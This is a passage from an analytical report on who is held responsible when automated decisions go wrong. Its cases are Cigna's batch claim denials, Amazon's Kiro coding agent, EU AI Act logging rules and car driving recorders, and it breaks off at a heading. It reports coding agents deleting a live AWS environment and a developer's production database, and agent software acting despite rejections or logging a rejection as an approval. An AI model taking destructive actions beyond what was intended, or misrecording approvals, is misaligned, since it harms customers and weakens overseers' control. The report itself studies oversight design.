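But it also raises the question of why a doctor had to sign at all. If the doctor was supposed to consider the individual patient, the screen needed to show more than codes. Two former Cigna doctors said it lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender, so more time looking at it would have made little difference.

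Proper review would also have needed more staff. Spending just one minute on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 5,000 hours, which is two months' full-time work for about 16 doctors. If an hour of a doctor's time costs $200, a one-minute review costs about $3.30, and the tests being claimed for typically cost a few hundred dollars. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and was "not efficient". Hiring them was a budget decision that no individual doctor could make.

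### The dashboard and Dr. Debby Day

A year later, a second report, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), covered slower and more serious decisions. It described a monthly "productivity dashboard" that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its medical directors so that each could compare their output with everyone else's. The dashboard may have overlapped with the scorecard that listed PxDx denials, since both were monthly spreadsheets from the same period.

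The dashboard gave each kind of task a "handle time". In early 2022 this was four minutes for a prior authorisation (a request to approve treatment in advance), two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Debby Day, a medical director there from 2005 to 2022, and others said they were maximums.

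Each doctor also had a score, and Cigna would not explain how it calculated it. The reporters worked out a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others:

score = (number of cases × handle time, added up over all types of case) ÷ hours worked

Suppose a doctor works 150 hours in a month and decides 1,500 prior authorisations. At four minutes each, she gets credit for 100 hours, so her score is 67 percent. To reach 70 percent she would have to decide 1,575, which would leave her an average of 5.7 working minutes for each. The target is therefore less strict than the four-minute figure suggests, at least for simple cases.

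Cigna said that the score measured how much of their time doctors spent on medical judgment instead of meetings or training. This fits the reporters' formula only if every case actually takes its handle time. A careful doctor who spent eight minutes on a four-minute case got credit for four, so the dashboard could not distinguish her from a doctor who spent four minutes on the case and four minutes idle.

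Day was one of the slower doctors. In January 2022 only a third of her colleagues had lower scores, and in February only a quarter. She said she was slow because she checked the files nurses had prepared, and that she found serious errors in them. In one file, a nurse had recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip.

In October 2020 Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70 percent, slightly below the median, and told her it could dismiss her if she failed. She complained to human resources, where an employee replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but had metrics "he must hold everyone to". Cigna did not dismiss her. She took leave in 2021 and retired the following spring.

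In its replies, Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it expected thorough and independent reviews from its doctors. It said an internal inquiry had found no wrongdoing and that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but it would not say how. Cigna said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing and did not use it to evaluate medical directors. It later added that managers might use the score to discuss an unusually slow doctor's work.

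The first of those last two statements is hard to reconcile with the second or with Day's improvement plan. Her manager had also written in a 2019 email that transaction volume was one factor in pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna denies that it tied pay to denials or handle times. Even if that is true, a doctor whose bonus depends partly on volume has a reason to hurry.

It is less clear that hurrying led to more denials. Day and another former medical director said that denying was quicker because nurses had already drafted the wording, and that colleagues called this "click and close". Cigna replied that approving is much faster, since a denial requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and sometimes a call to the treating doctor. Cigna probably has timing data for approvals and denials that could settle the question.

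Day's performance is also hard to judge without better data. Her slowness may have protected patients, or she may have checked many files that were already correct. She told reporters that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but that nobody would tell them. If appeals overturned her decisions much less often than those of faster colleagues, the extra time was worthwhile.

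### Why the records pointed to the employer

The leaked spreadsheets covered many reviewers. If a patient's lawyer had obtained only one doctor's log, Cigna could have treated that doctor as an exception. A monthly table of everyone's output makes this defence much harder, because it shows that the company knew how fast its doctors were working and let them continue.

The reporters also had parts of the working-conditions record: the handle times, the presentation about the nerve test and Day's improvement plan. Together these showed why the reviews were so fast. The operator records from Tempe reached the public months before most of the evidence about Uber's management, but in Cigna's case both kinds of evidence came out in the same articles.

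This mattered only because it became known outside the company. Former employees talked to reporters, some anonymously because of confidentiality agreements, and Muney described the system openly. Day had recorded a call in which her manager said "we need to get your productivity up". Cigna said the recording was illegal because the manager was in California, where everyone on a private call must consent to being recorded. Day said she was in North Carolina, where one person's consent is enough. A reviewer has rather weak protection if she has to rely on a secret recording to show what her employer asked of her.

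However, the records also tied denials to individual doctors, and ProPublica named the three with the highest published totals. None of them responded to its attempts to contact them. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* named one of them again and called her 60,000 denials in a month the "most astonishing claim" in the case. Her total is less surprising given that someone had to sign the denials the software produced.

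The three doctors account for almost 90 percent of the 300,000 denials. They could have been unusually willing to sign, or Cigna could have given most of the PxDx work to a few people. The published figures do not show who assigned the work. The doctors bear some responsibility either way, since they signed medical decisions about patients whose files they had apparently not read. But Cigna designed the batches, counted them every month and could have stopped the practice at any time.

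The speed of the reviews also does not show how many denials were wrong. Axios reported that about 80 percent of appealed denials were overturned, but it gave no source and wrongly described the claims as "pre-approved". Even if the figure is right, Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so the overturned appeals would establish errors in about 4 percent of all denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among denials that were not appealed could be much lower than 80 percent.

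### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

In July 2023, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued two Cigna companies in federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in a similar position, but the case concerns only the named patients unless the court certifies a class.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants'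 Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

Drozd used the 1.2 seconds in the same way. California law allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny a request on medical grounds. Drozd reasoned that, if the patients' account was true, doctors who spent so little time could not even oversee the algorithm. The short review time therefore counted against Cigna, as a sign that it had not provided the review it promised. He did not decide whether the figure was accurate, and Cigna can still dispute it.

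Other records helped Cigna. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that there were no such letters for Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs. The three plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx had not processed their claims. Only Cigna could see which system had handled a claim, so the plaintiffs could hardly have had such evidence.

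A letter also counted against another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch. The patients' complaint said he had received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, so Drozd ruled that two of Rentsch's three claims were too late. Five weeks later, in its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied sending the letter.

The patients chose not to amend their complaint after the ruling, so Kisting-Leung and the two others without PxDx letters were out of the case. A fourth plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, left in August 2026, leaving two of the original six. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) gives no reason for the dismissal.

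| Claim | March 2025 ruling | Plaintiffs left after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna wrongly refused benefits | Dismissed for all six, who had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment | None |
| Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans' terms | Continues for three | Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch |
| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Continues for two | Dababneh |

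The surviving claims are about how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could win without proving that any particular test was necessary. The remedies they seek include an order requiring Cigna to change that process.

The patients' lawyers now have far more material than the reporters did. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were testifying once for use in both this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar class action in Connecticut. The pages may well show how Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds and who assigned the batches, but much of this could stay confidential unless the case reaches trial.

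In the stipulation, both sides asked Drozd to move the deadline for the patients' class-certification brief to 29 October 2026, with the last reply due in March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the doctors signed the denials.

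## Amazon's coding agent and the engineer's permissions

Cigna's doctors signed each batch of denials, but a software engineer who lets a coding agent work under her login may sign nothing, and the log can still list the agent's actions as hers. In December 2025, an agent called Kiro reportedly deleted part of a live system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and a service in mainland China was down for 13 hours. Amazon called it "user error, not AI error", while employees pointed to the permissions its agents had.

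### How an agent acts as its user

When a cloud provider receives a request, such as "delete this database", it uses the accompanying credentials to identify the account and check what that account may do. It cannot see who typed the request. A coding agent on an engineer's computer generally uses the credentials stored there. According to the documentation for one AWS service that connects agents to the cloud, the service "uses your credentials" and needs the same permissions as a direct request. So if an engineer asks an agent to fix a slow database and the agent deletes it, the basic log entry shows that the engineer's account requested the deletion.

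In a security article from April 2026, AWS explains why it is dangerous to give an agent an engineer's permissions. Engineers often have broad permissions because their employers trust their judgment. An engineer may be able to delete any file in the company's storage, but she knows which ones customers depend on. An agent with her credentials can delete the same files without that judgment, and can make thousands of requests in seconds. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds.

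The same article describes ways to tell an agent's requests from an engineer's. They depend on how the agent connects.

| How the agent reaches AWS | Can the marker separate agent from engineer? |
|---|---|
| Through a connecting server that AWS runs | Yes; AWS adds the marker, and callers cannot forge it |
| Through a connecting server that the customer runs | Only if someone has programmed the server to add a tag |
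| Through direct commands | No; the request carries no marker |

In March 2026, three months after the outage, AWS described the automatic marker as a recent addition. With one login method, AWS can also link an agent's requests to the sign-in session they came from. This shows whose session the agent was using, but not whether that person knew about a particular request.

### The December outage

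Most of what the public knows comes from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), which cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup a program runs on). Engineers often rebuild test environments this way, but rebuilding a live one interrupts the service.

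The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's two mainland China regions. The damage was small. Amazon wrote in a rebuttal that it had received no customer inquiries and that no other service was affected. It called the interruption "brief" but did not give a duration. An AWS outage two months earlier had lasted 15 hours and taken ChatGPT and many other services offline.

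Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which it described as a problem of access control, not AI autonomy. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

Employees said that Amazon treated its agents as extensions of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. They also said the engineers involved had not needed approval from a second person, which such changes normally require. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

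In both accounts, excessive permissions made the outage possible. They differ mainly on whether it mattered that an agent held them. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and an engineer with those permissions could indeed have deleted the environment herself. But AWS's own security advice is that broad permissions are riskier when an agent holds them, because nobody may stop to consider whether a deletion is sensible.

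Amazon's point about Kiro's default setting also leaves open why the authorisation prompt did not prevent the deletion. Broad permissions cannot explain this, because they determine what an agent can do, while the prompt determines whether it has to ask first. The engineer may have switched the prompts off, or approved a request without understanding it. The answer is probably in Amazon's internal review of the incident, which the company has not published.

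The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the incident had happened in AWS.

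### Peer review and the target for AI use

After the December outage, AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* comments that adding these safeguards only afterwards seems inconsistent with blaming the user. The timing is a reasonable ground for suspicion but weak proof of fault. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as evidence of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. The new rule does show that requiring a second person's approval was a practical precaution.

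The reason there was no second approval is less clear. The engineers bear more of the blame if they skipped a required step, while whoever designed the system bears more if it let them go ahead alone. The word "mandatory" suggests that the system had not enforced peer review before. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say whether the new rule covers production access for an agent, the kind of access that caused the trouble.

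Employees also said that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking adoption closely. A weekly target does not require anyone to let an agent change a live system unsupervised, so it explains little about this decision, but it makes it harder to treat the use of AI tools as the engineer's private choice. By November 2026 the company had revised its engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes* (Bishop, 2026).

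One of Kiro's teams has since described a more restricted arrangement in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). The team's agent investigates alarms with read-only access to AWS accounts. The software logs every step, and each claim in the agent's report links to the query behind it. In one case, the agent produced a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and the engineer on duty chose the next step in a one-sentence reply.

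An agent with read-only access to an account cannot delete anything in it. But Kiro might not have been able to do its December task under the same limits, because repairing a fault needs more access than diagnosing one. The engineer's one-sentence reply would look careless in a log that left out the report she had read. With the report and its links, a reviewer could check whether the evidence supported her decision.

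### The retail outages of March 2026

The second dispute concerned Amazon's online shop, which runs separately from AWS. In March 2026 the shop's website and app failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to complete purchases. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting.

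A briefing note for that meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The newspaper had seen both versions of the note.

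Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

This reply contradicts the original note less than it seems to. Amazon was discussing outages from a single week, while the note described a pattern going back months. Their categories also differed. An engineer who asks an AI tool what to do and then makes the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code.

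The deletion could have been a correction, perhaps because a manager found the evidence for a trend weak. It could also have been an attempt to keep an embarrassing explanation out of the discussion. Amazon's rebuttal did not mention the deletion. The document's edit history and a list of the incidents with their causes would help show which it was. Either way, engineers who saw only the final version missed a possible explanation that concerned the company's safeguards and not just their own mistakes.

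The accounts conflict more directly on approvals. The newspaper reported that the note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, with two reviews before each deployment. This rule could be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not they involved AI.

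A second reviewer helps only if they examine the change. One Amazon engineer, quoted anonymously in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), said people were relying on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, the extra reviews may add names to the log without catching many more errors.

### What an approval log proves

An approval log can show which account was used to choose "approve" or "reject", and when, but not what happened next. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agent software followed such decisions. They gave it approvals and rejections in simulated or isolated systems, then checked which actions it had carried out.

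| What they tested | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI models doing retail tasks | Approved action not completed | 7 of 300 approvals |
| CrewAI, a framework for building agents | After a pause, the software kept the approval but did not run the action | 336 of 672 approvals |
| Agno, another framework, doing banking tasks | Transfer went ahead although a condition of its approval no longer held | All 4 cases with each model |
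| Public workflows on the automation platform n8n | Action went ahead after a rejection | 4 of 59 workflows |

In the retail tests, the models carried out none of the 300 actions that a person had rejected. In the four n8n workflows, the fault was in how people had connected the steps. Three workflows never checked whether the answer was yes or no before acting, and one of these published a social media post whatever the answer was. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved".

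The researchers chose cases likely to expose faults, so these rates do not measure how often approvals fail in ordinary companies. But the faults exist in software people can use today, and at least some are easy to repair. Changing one word in the fourth workflow fixed it, and CrewAI completed all 672 approved actions after its scheduling was corrected.

Either kind of failure could be serious for an overseer. If Marta had rejected the €48,000 payment in a system like the fourth workflow, the record would name her as the person who approved it. If she had approved cancelling a fraudulent payment and the software had lost the instruction, the payment would still have gone through, and a manager might assume that she had never acted. Her decision, the instruction the software sent and the resulting bank transfer are separate facts, and an approval log may contain only her decision.

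In the Kiro outage, there may have been no approval to record. In computer security, "authorised" usually means that an account had permission to do something, whereas in ordinary speech it means that a person decided to allow it. A log can correctly record the deletion as authorised in the security sense even if the engineer never knew Kiro was about to delete anything.

### Whether "user error" and "design error" are rivals

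Nolan's article describes a case where the two labels clearly fit the same person. Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website when it erased the live site and its database. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation had misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. Whether his mistake was one of use or of design hardly matters, because he had both used the system and arranged its safeguards.

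At Amazon, different people may have done those two jobs. The company says the user's error was a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). But it has not said who configured the role, and engineers in large companies often do not decide how much access they get. AWS recommends that security teams set limits that individual developers cannot override. If an administrator gave the engineer too much access, "user error" is a misleading name for a mistake in the design of the company's access controls.

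The labels truly conflict if the engineer broke a clear rule. Suppose Amazon had provided a restricted role for agents, but the engineer chose a more powerful one and switched off Kiro's prompts to save time. The engineer would then bear most of the blame, although Amazon would still have to explain why one person could do this to a live system. If the engineer instead used the team's standard role and settings, the phrase would make the engineer something close to a moral crumple zone. Amazon has at least not named the engineer, which limits the harm.

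On the published evidence, "user error" and "design error" seem to describe largely the same fault. Someone set the permissions too broadly, and nothing else in the system stopped the deletion. Amazon came close to accepting this in the retail case, when it said its own systems had allowed a user error to spread.

Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer the label "user error". When Amazon uses Kiro itself, the user is an Amazon employee, so customers can hold Amazon responsible under either label. If the same thing happened at another business, calling it "user error" would move responsibility from Amazon to its customer. AWS told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control" and that users must configure which actions it can take, which already supports that position.

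## Rules that put a named person in the record

Amazon did not name the engineer whose agent deleted part of its cloud service. Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use AI to recognise people at a distance will have to log who confirmed each match. The Act also requires employers to give overseers enough training, authority and support, but the log does not have to show whether employers did so.

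### The AI Act's logging and oversight duties

The Act's detailed logging and oversight duties cover "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The duties are split between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

**Logging.** The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works, but for most systems the article lists no specific entries. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. For these systems the log must include at least:

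- when each use started and ended
- the database the system searched
- the input, such as a camera image, that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A deployer may not act on a remote biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the EU AI Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, both people may work for the same organisation, and logging the two verifications automatically "could be sufficient".

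Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, and data protection law can change either minimum. Deployers must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

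None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for most of the uses above, including remote biometric identification. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the later dates. It also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and companies now only have to take measures to support such learning. The duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

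### What the log would show after a wrongful match

Suppose a football stadium lawfully uses face recognition to keep out banned supporters. The system wrongly matches a visitor, Daniel, to a man on the watch list. Two guards, Eva and Tom, confirm the match, and stewards remove Daniel in front of his children.

| Question about the match | Does the minimum log have to answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which image and watch list did the system use? | Yes |
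| Who checked the match? | Yes |
| What did each guard decide, and when? | Not expressly |
| Did Tom see Eva's answer before giving his own? | No |
| What did their screens show? | No |
| How many matches had they checked that evening? | Not directly, but the entries could be counted |
| Could they reject a match without asking a manager? | No |

If the photograph on the watch list was ten years old or had the wrong name, the log's database entry would also help investigators trace the mistake to whoever maintained the list. But the minimum log identifies the guards directly, while most of the evidence about their working conditions is elsewhere or does not exist.

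Whether the two guards worked separately matters a lot. If the system produces 40 false matches in an evening and each guard wrongly confirms one in ten, a stadium with one guard would remove four innocent people. With two guards whose mistakes are independent, it would remove 0.4 on average, or two people every five evenings. If Tom sees Eva's answer and always agrees with her, the number goes back up to four. The log could contain the same two names whether Tom judged separately or copied Eva.

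The Act does require other evidence. A provider's technical documentation must include a basic description of the user interface, which would show roughly what the guards' screens looked like, though not what they displayed when Daniel arrived. The stadium would also need to show that Eva and Tom had the training, authority and support that the law requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart instead. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they have the authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention and how to escalate a problem.

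That would cover authority fairly well, but these articles don't expressly require a record of workload. The guards arguably lacked the "necessary support" if they had ten seconds for each match. A court might accept this argument, but Daniel or the guards would probably need the stadium's staffing records to prove it.

The provider's instructions could also become the standard for judging the guards. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that how far people followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. A provider can easily write an instruction to examine every match carefully, but if the stadium never gave Eva time to follow it, the record with her name on it could make her look at fault.

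*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on a European Commission discussion forum, raises the same problem in medicine. Six months after a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but perhaps not what the clinician saw or whether intervention was still possible. Royce Priem replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so nobody can reconstruct them later unless a system recorded them at the time.

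EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrongful match can do far more harm in those areas than at a stadium. Article 12 requires the log to name the people who carried out the check, so it is unclear whether the log must name anyone when the check is waived. The police must still document each search of recorded footage in the case file, and they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from such a search.

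### Who answers for an overseer's mistake

Darapaneni and colleagues title one section of their book "Oversight Is Not Accountability", and in their example they hold a lender accountable for the accounts its agent freezes. A human check can be seen as a safety control, like a lock or an alarm, that an organisation installs to manage its own risk. If the control fails, the organisation is still accountable for the result.

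The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places responsibility on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and requires it to be able to show that it complies. Employees normally act on the controller's behalf. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered a claim against juris, a German legal database company that had sent a lawyer advertising despite his objections. The company blamed an employee for not following instructions. The court held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority.

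By the same reasoning, the stadium could not answer Daniel's data protection claim just by naming Eva and Tom, though their names would help show whether its control had worked. But the GDPR does not stop the stadium from disciplining the guards or settle whether they committed an offence. An employee who uses the system for a private purpose, such as looking for an ex-partner, may also become responsible as a controller.

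Daniel might not even learn who the guards were. In a 2023 case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S, the same court held that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done so, even if the log named them. He could get the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the court would also have to consider the employees' rights.

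### Data protection limits on recording overseers

The GDPR also protects Eva and Tom, because log entries about them are their personal data. Their employer needs a legal basis for collecting the entries, must tell them about the collection, and may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because employees cannot easily refuse.

These rules make some kinds of recording much easier to justify than others. The AI Act will require a record of the guards' names, and recording the time of each decision clearly helps trace errors. Continuous video of their faces would be much harder to defend, especially if a less intrusive record could provide the same information. The stadium also could not assume it may use the log to rank its guards by speed, since that is a different purpose from tracing wrongful matches.

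EU countries can add their own rules for employees' data. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, also have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

Data protection can make it harder to clear an overseer as well as to accuse one. In Marta's case, the fairest comparison was with her colleagues' review times, which are also personal data. The employer could reduce the problem by releasing the team's average or removing the names. Marta could also use the GDPR to request the entries about herself, but this would not usually get her the company's staffing plans or fault reports.

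Most of the working-conditions record contains little personal data. A company can record that it set a target of 600 approvals a shift, or that it postponed a repair, without monitoring anyone more closely. Privacy is a good reason not to film an overseer's face all day, but it doesn't justify leaving managers' decisions out of the record.

### Oregon's review form

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) relies more on the reviewer accepting responsibility. The June form requires state agencies to set out what a reviewer must check, who may do it and who gives final approval. A review log is optional, and for many uses, sending a document or closing a ticket is enough to show that someone reviewed it.

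In the form's example of a low-risk internal use, the reviewer must scan the output and verify facts that would cause harm if wrong. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", and be comfortable with that.

This is quick, makes a careless approval feel less routine, and gives reviewers a reason to stop if they cannot honestly say the sentence. Under the form, a well-designed AI system should also supply citations and traceable sources, and higher-risk uses must have more detailed safeguards.

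But the words "on me" make the reviewer responsible for any error, whatever caused it. The form allows reviewers to check only a sample when AI processes repetitive documents. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 of 1,000 scanned forms at random, and the software has misread ten of the 1,000. The sample has about a 60 percent chance of containing none of the ten, so the reviewer could follow the guidance and still release all ten misread forms. A fairer sentence would be "I made the checks this task requires, and I had the time and information to make them".

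The form probably matters more for workplace blame than for lawsuits. Oregon law generally requires the state to defend and indemnify employees who are sued over their work, except in cases of serious misconduct. An agency could still quote the sentence in a disciplinary hearing, and the form doesn't require the agency to record how much time the reviewer had.

### Recorders that show who was driving

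Carmakers and regulators faced the narrower question of whether the person or the machine was in control at a given moment. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. According to the text on MarkLines, an automotive information site, such a system drives instead of the driver, who can override it at any time. The system must hand over control safely and be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

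Cars with these systems carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The UN group working on such recorders wanted data that could establish the cause of a crash and the status of the system and the driver, according to *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021). Germany has its own recording rule in section 63a of its Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909).

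| Type of event | UN Regulation 157 | Section 63a |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control | System switched on or off, with how the driver switched it off | Every change between driver and system |
| Takeover request | Request and its reason, such as a planned exit, an unexpected event or an unavailable driver | Request |
| Fault | Severe system failure or vehicle failure | Technical fault |
| Emergency | Emergency manoeuvres, automatic safe stops, and any reduction or suppression of the driver's inputs | Not listed |
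| Collision | Detected collision | Not listed |
| Details | Date and time to the second | Satellite position and time |

The German law allows a driver to look away while the system drives, but he must stay alert enough to take back control without delay when the system asks or when obvious circumstances make it unsuitable. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) explains that after a crash, the law presumes the driver was at fault unless he proves that he took proper care. The paper describes section 63a as a way to tell a late takeover from a system malfunction, so the log kept under that section may be the driver's best evidence.

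Suppose a car hits a barrier at 15:00:30 with the system still active.

- **No request:** The driver had permission to look away, and the car never asked for help. This is strong evidence for the driver, unless the danger was obvious.
- **A request at 15:00:28:** Two seconds is probably too little time for someone who was reading to look up, understand the situation and steer. The log again helps the driver.
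- **A request at 15:00:10:** The driver had 20 seconds and did not take over. This is strong evidence against the driver, unless he was ill or the warning was faulty.

A fourth possibility is that the driver took control at 15:00:27. A log with only that entry would make him look responsible, since he was driving when the car crashed. If the log also contains a request at 15:00:26, it shows that the car asked him to take over in an emergency, four seconds before the crash. In Avery's experiments, people blamed the driver heavily even when the accident happened moments after the handover, so recording how little time he had might help correct that tendency.

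If a recorder stores only whole seconds, a recorded gap of three seconds could be closer to two or four. The required entries also do not show whether the driver noticed the warning. A Deutscher Bundestag paper explains that taking over "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which courts must judge case by case. The log can show how long the driver hesitated, but not whether the driver was to blame.

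The recorder reduces the risk to drivers but does not remove it. Drivers remain especially exposed when the system fails to detect its own limits, because they must then notice the obvious circumstances themselves, and the log may contain no takeover request to show when the problem began. When Germany debated these rules in 2017, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, complained in an opinion published by the Deutscher Bundestag that the bill shifted the remaining risks heavily onto drivers.

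### Who can read the driving data

These recorders lack the protection that aviation rules give cockpit audio. Section 63a allows authorities that punish traffic offences to request the data, but only as much as they need for the case. According to UN working party minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, people could use DSSAD data to decide liability, but this was not the main purpose. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a presentation by the British transport research company TRL, notes that the data can also show whether the system followed its own emergency procedure.

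After an accident, the vehicle's registered keeper must arrange for people with a legal claim to receive the data they need. This gives an injured person a clearer route to the data than having to ask a manufacturer that controls the crash files, as Tesla did. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. In Britain, manufacturers must document how to download the data and how long the recorder keeps it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

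These entries do not show why the software failed. The Bundestag's researchers report that insurers often struggle to recover money from manufacturers because software defects are hard to prove and access to system data is limited. Recorder data may be enough to clear a driver but not to prove a claim against the manufacturer.

**Driverless vehicles.** Germany requires much fuller records when a remote supervisor oversees a vehicle that has no driver, including when the supervisor approved a manoeuvre, the commands sent to the vehicle, the software version and the connection delay. The keeper must store the data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after accidents, near misses and operating faults. Such a rule would have given investigators of Waymo's school bus incident in Austin the connection delay, but not necessarily the image the agent saw or the number of requests waiting.

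Germany's vehicle authority can also collect the supervisor's name and proof of their qualifications, subject to the law on employee data. The presumption of fault that applies to a driver does not apply to the supervisor, so an injured person has to prove that the supervisor negligently or deliberately failed in a duty. That seems fair, because a remote supervisor depends on the information the vehicle sends, and German law requires the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre only if that information is good enough to judge it.

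Little is known about how well the rules for drivers work in practice. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for cars that let drivers look away from the road, but announced in early 2026 that they would drop the feature because of high costs and low demand.

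## How a log could show what the overseer was able to do

Germany's driving recorders can show how much time a driver had to take over. A bare approval log for an AI agent's work records less about the reviewer, often just a name, a decision and a time. A better log would let an outsider work out, after an incident, whether the overseer could have prevented it. The overseer could have done so only with the right information, enough time, the authority to intervene and working controls.

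### The fields each condition needs

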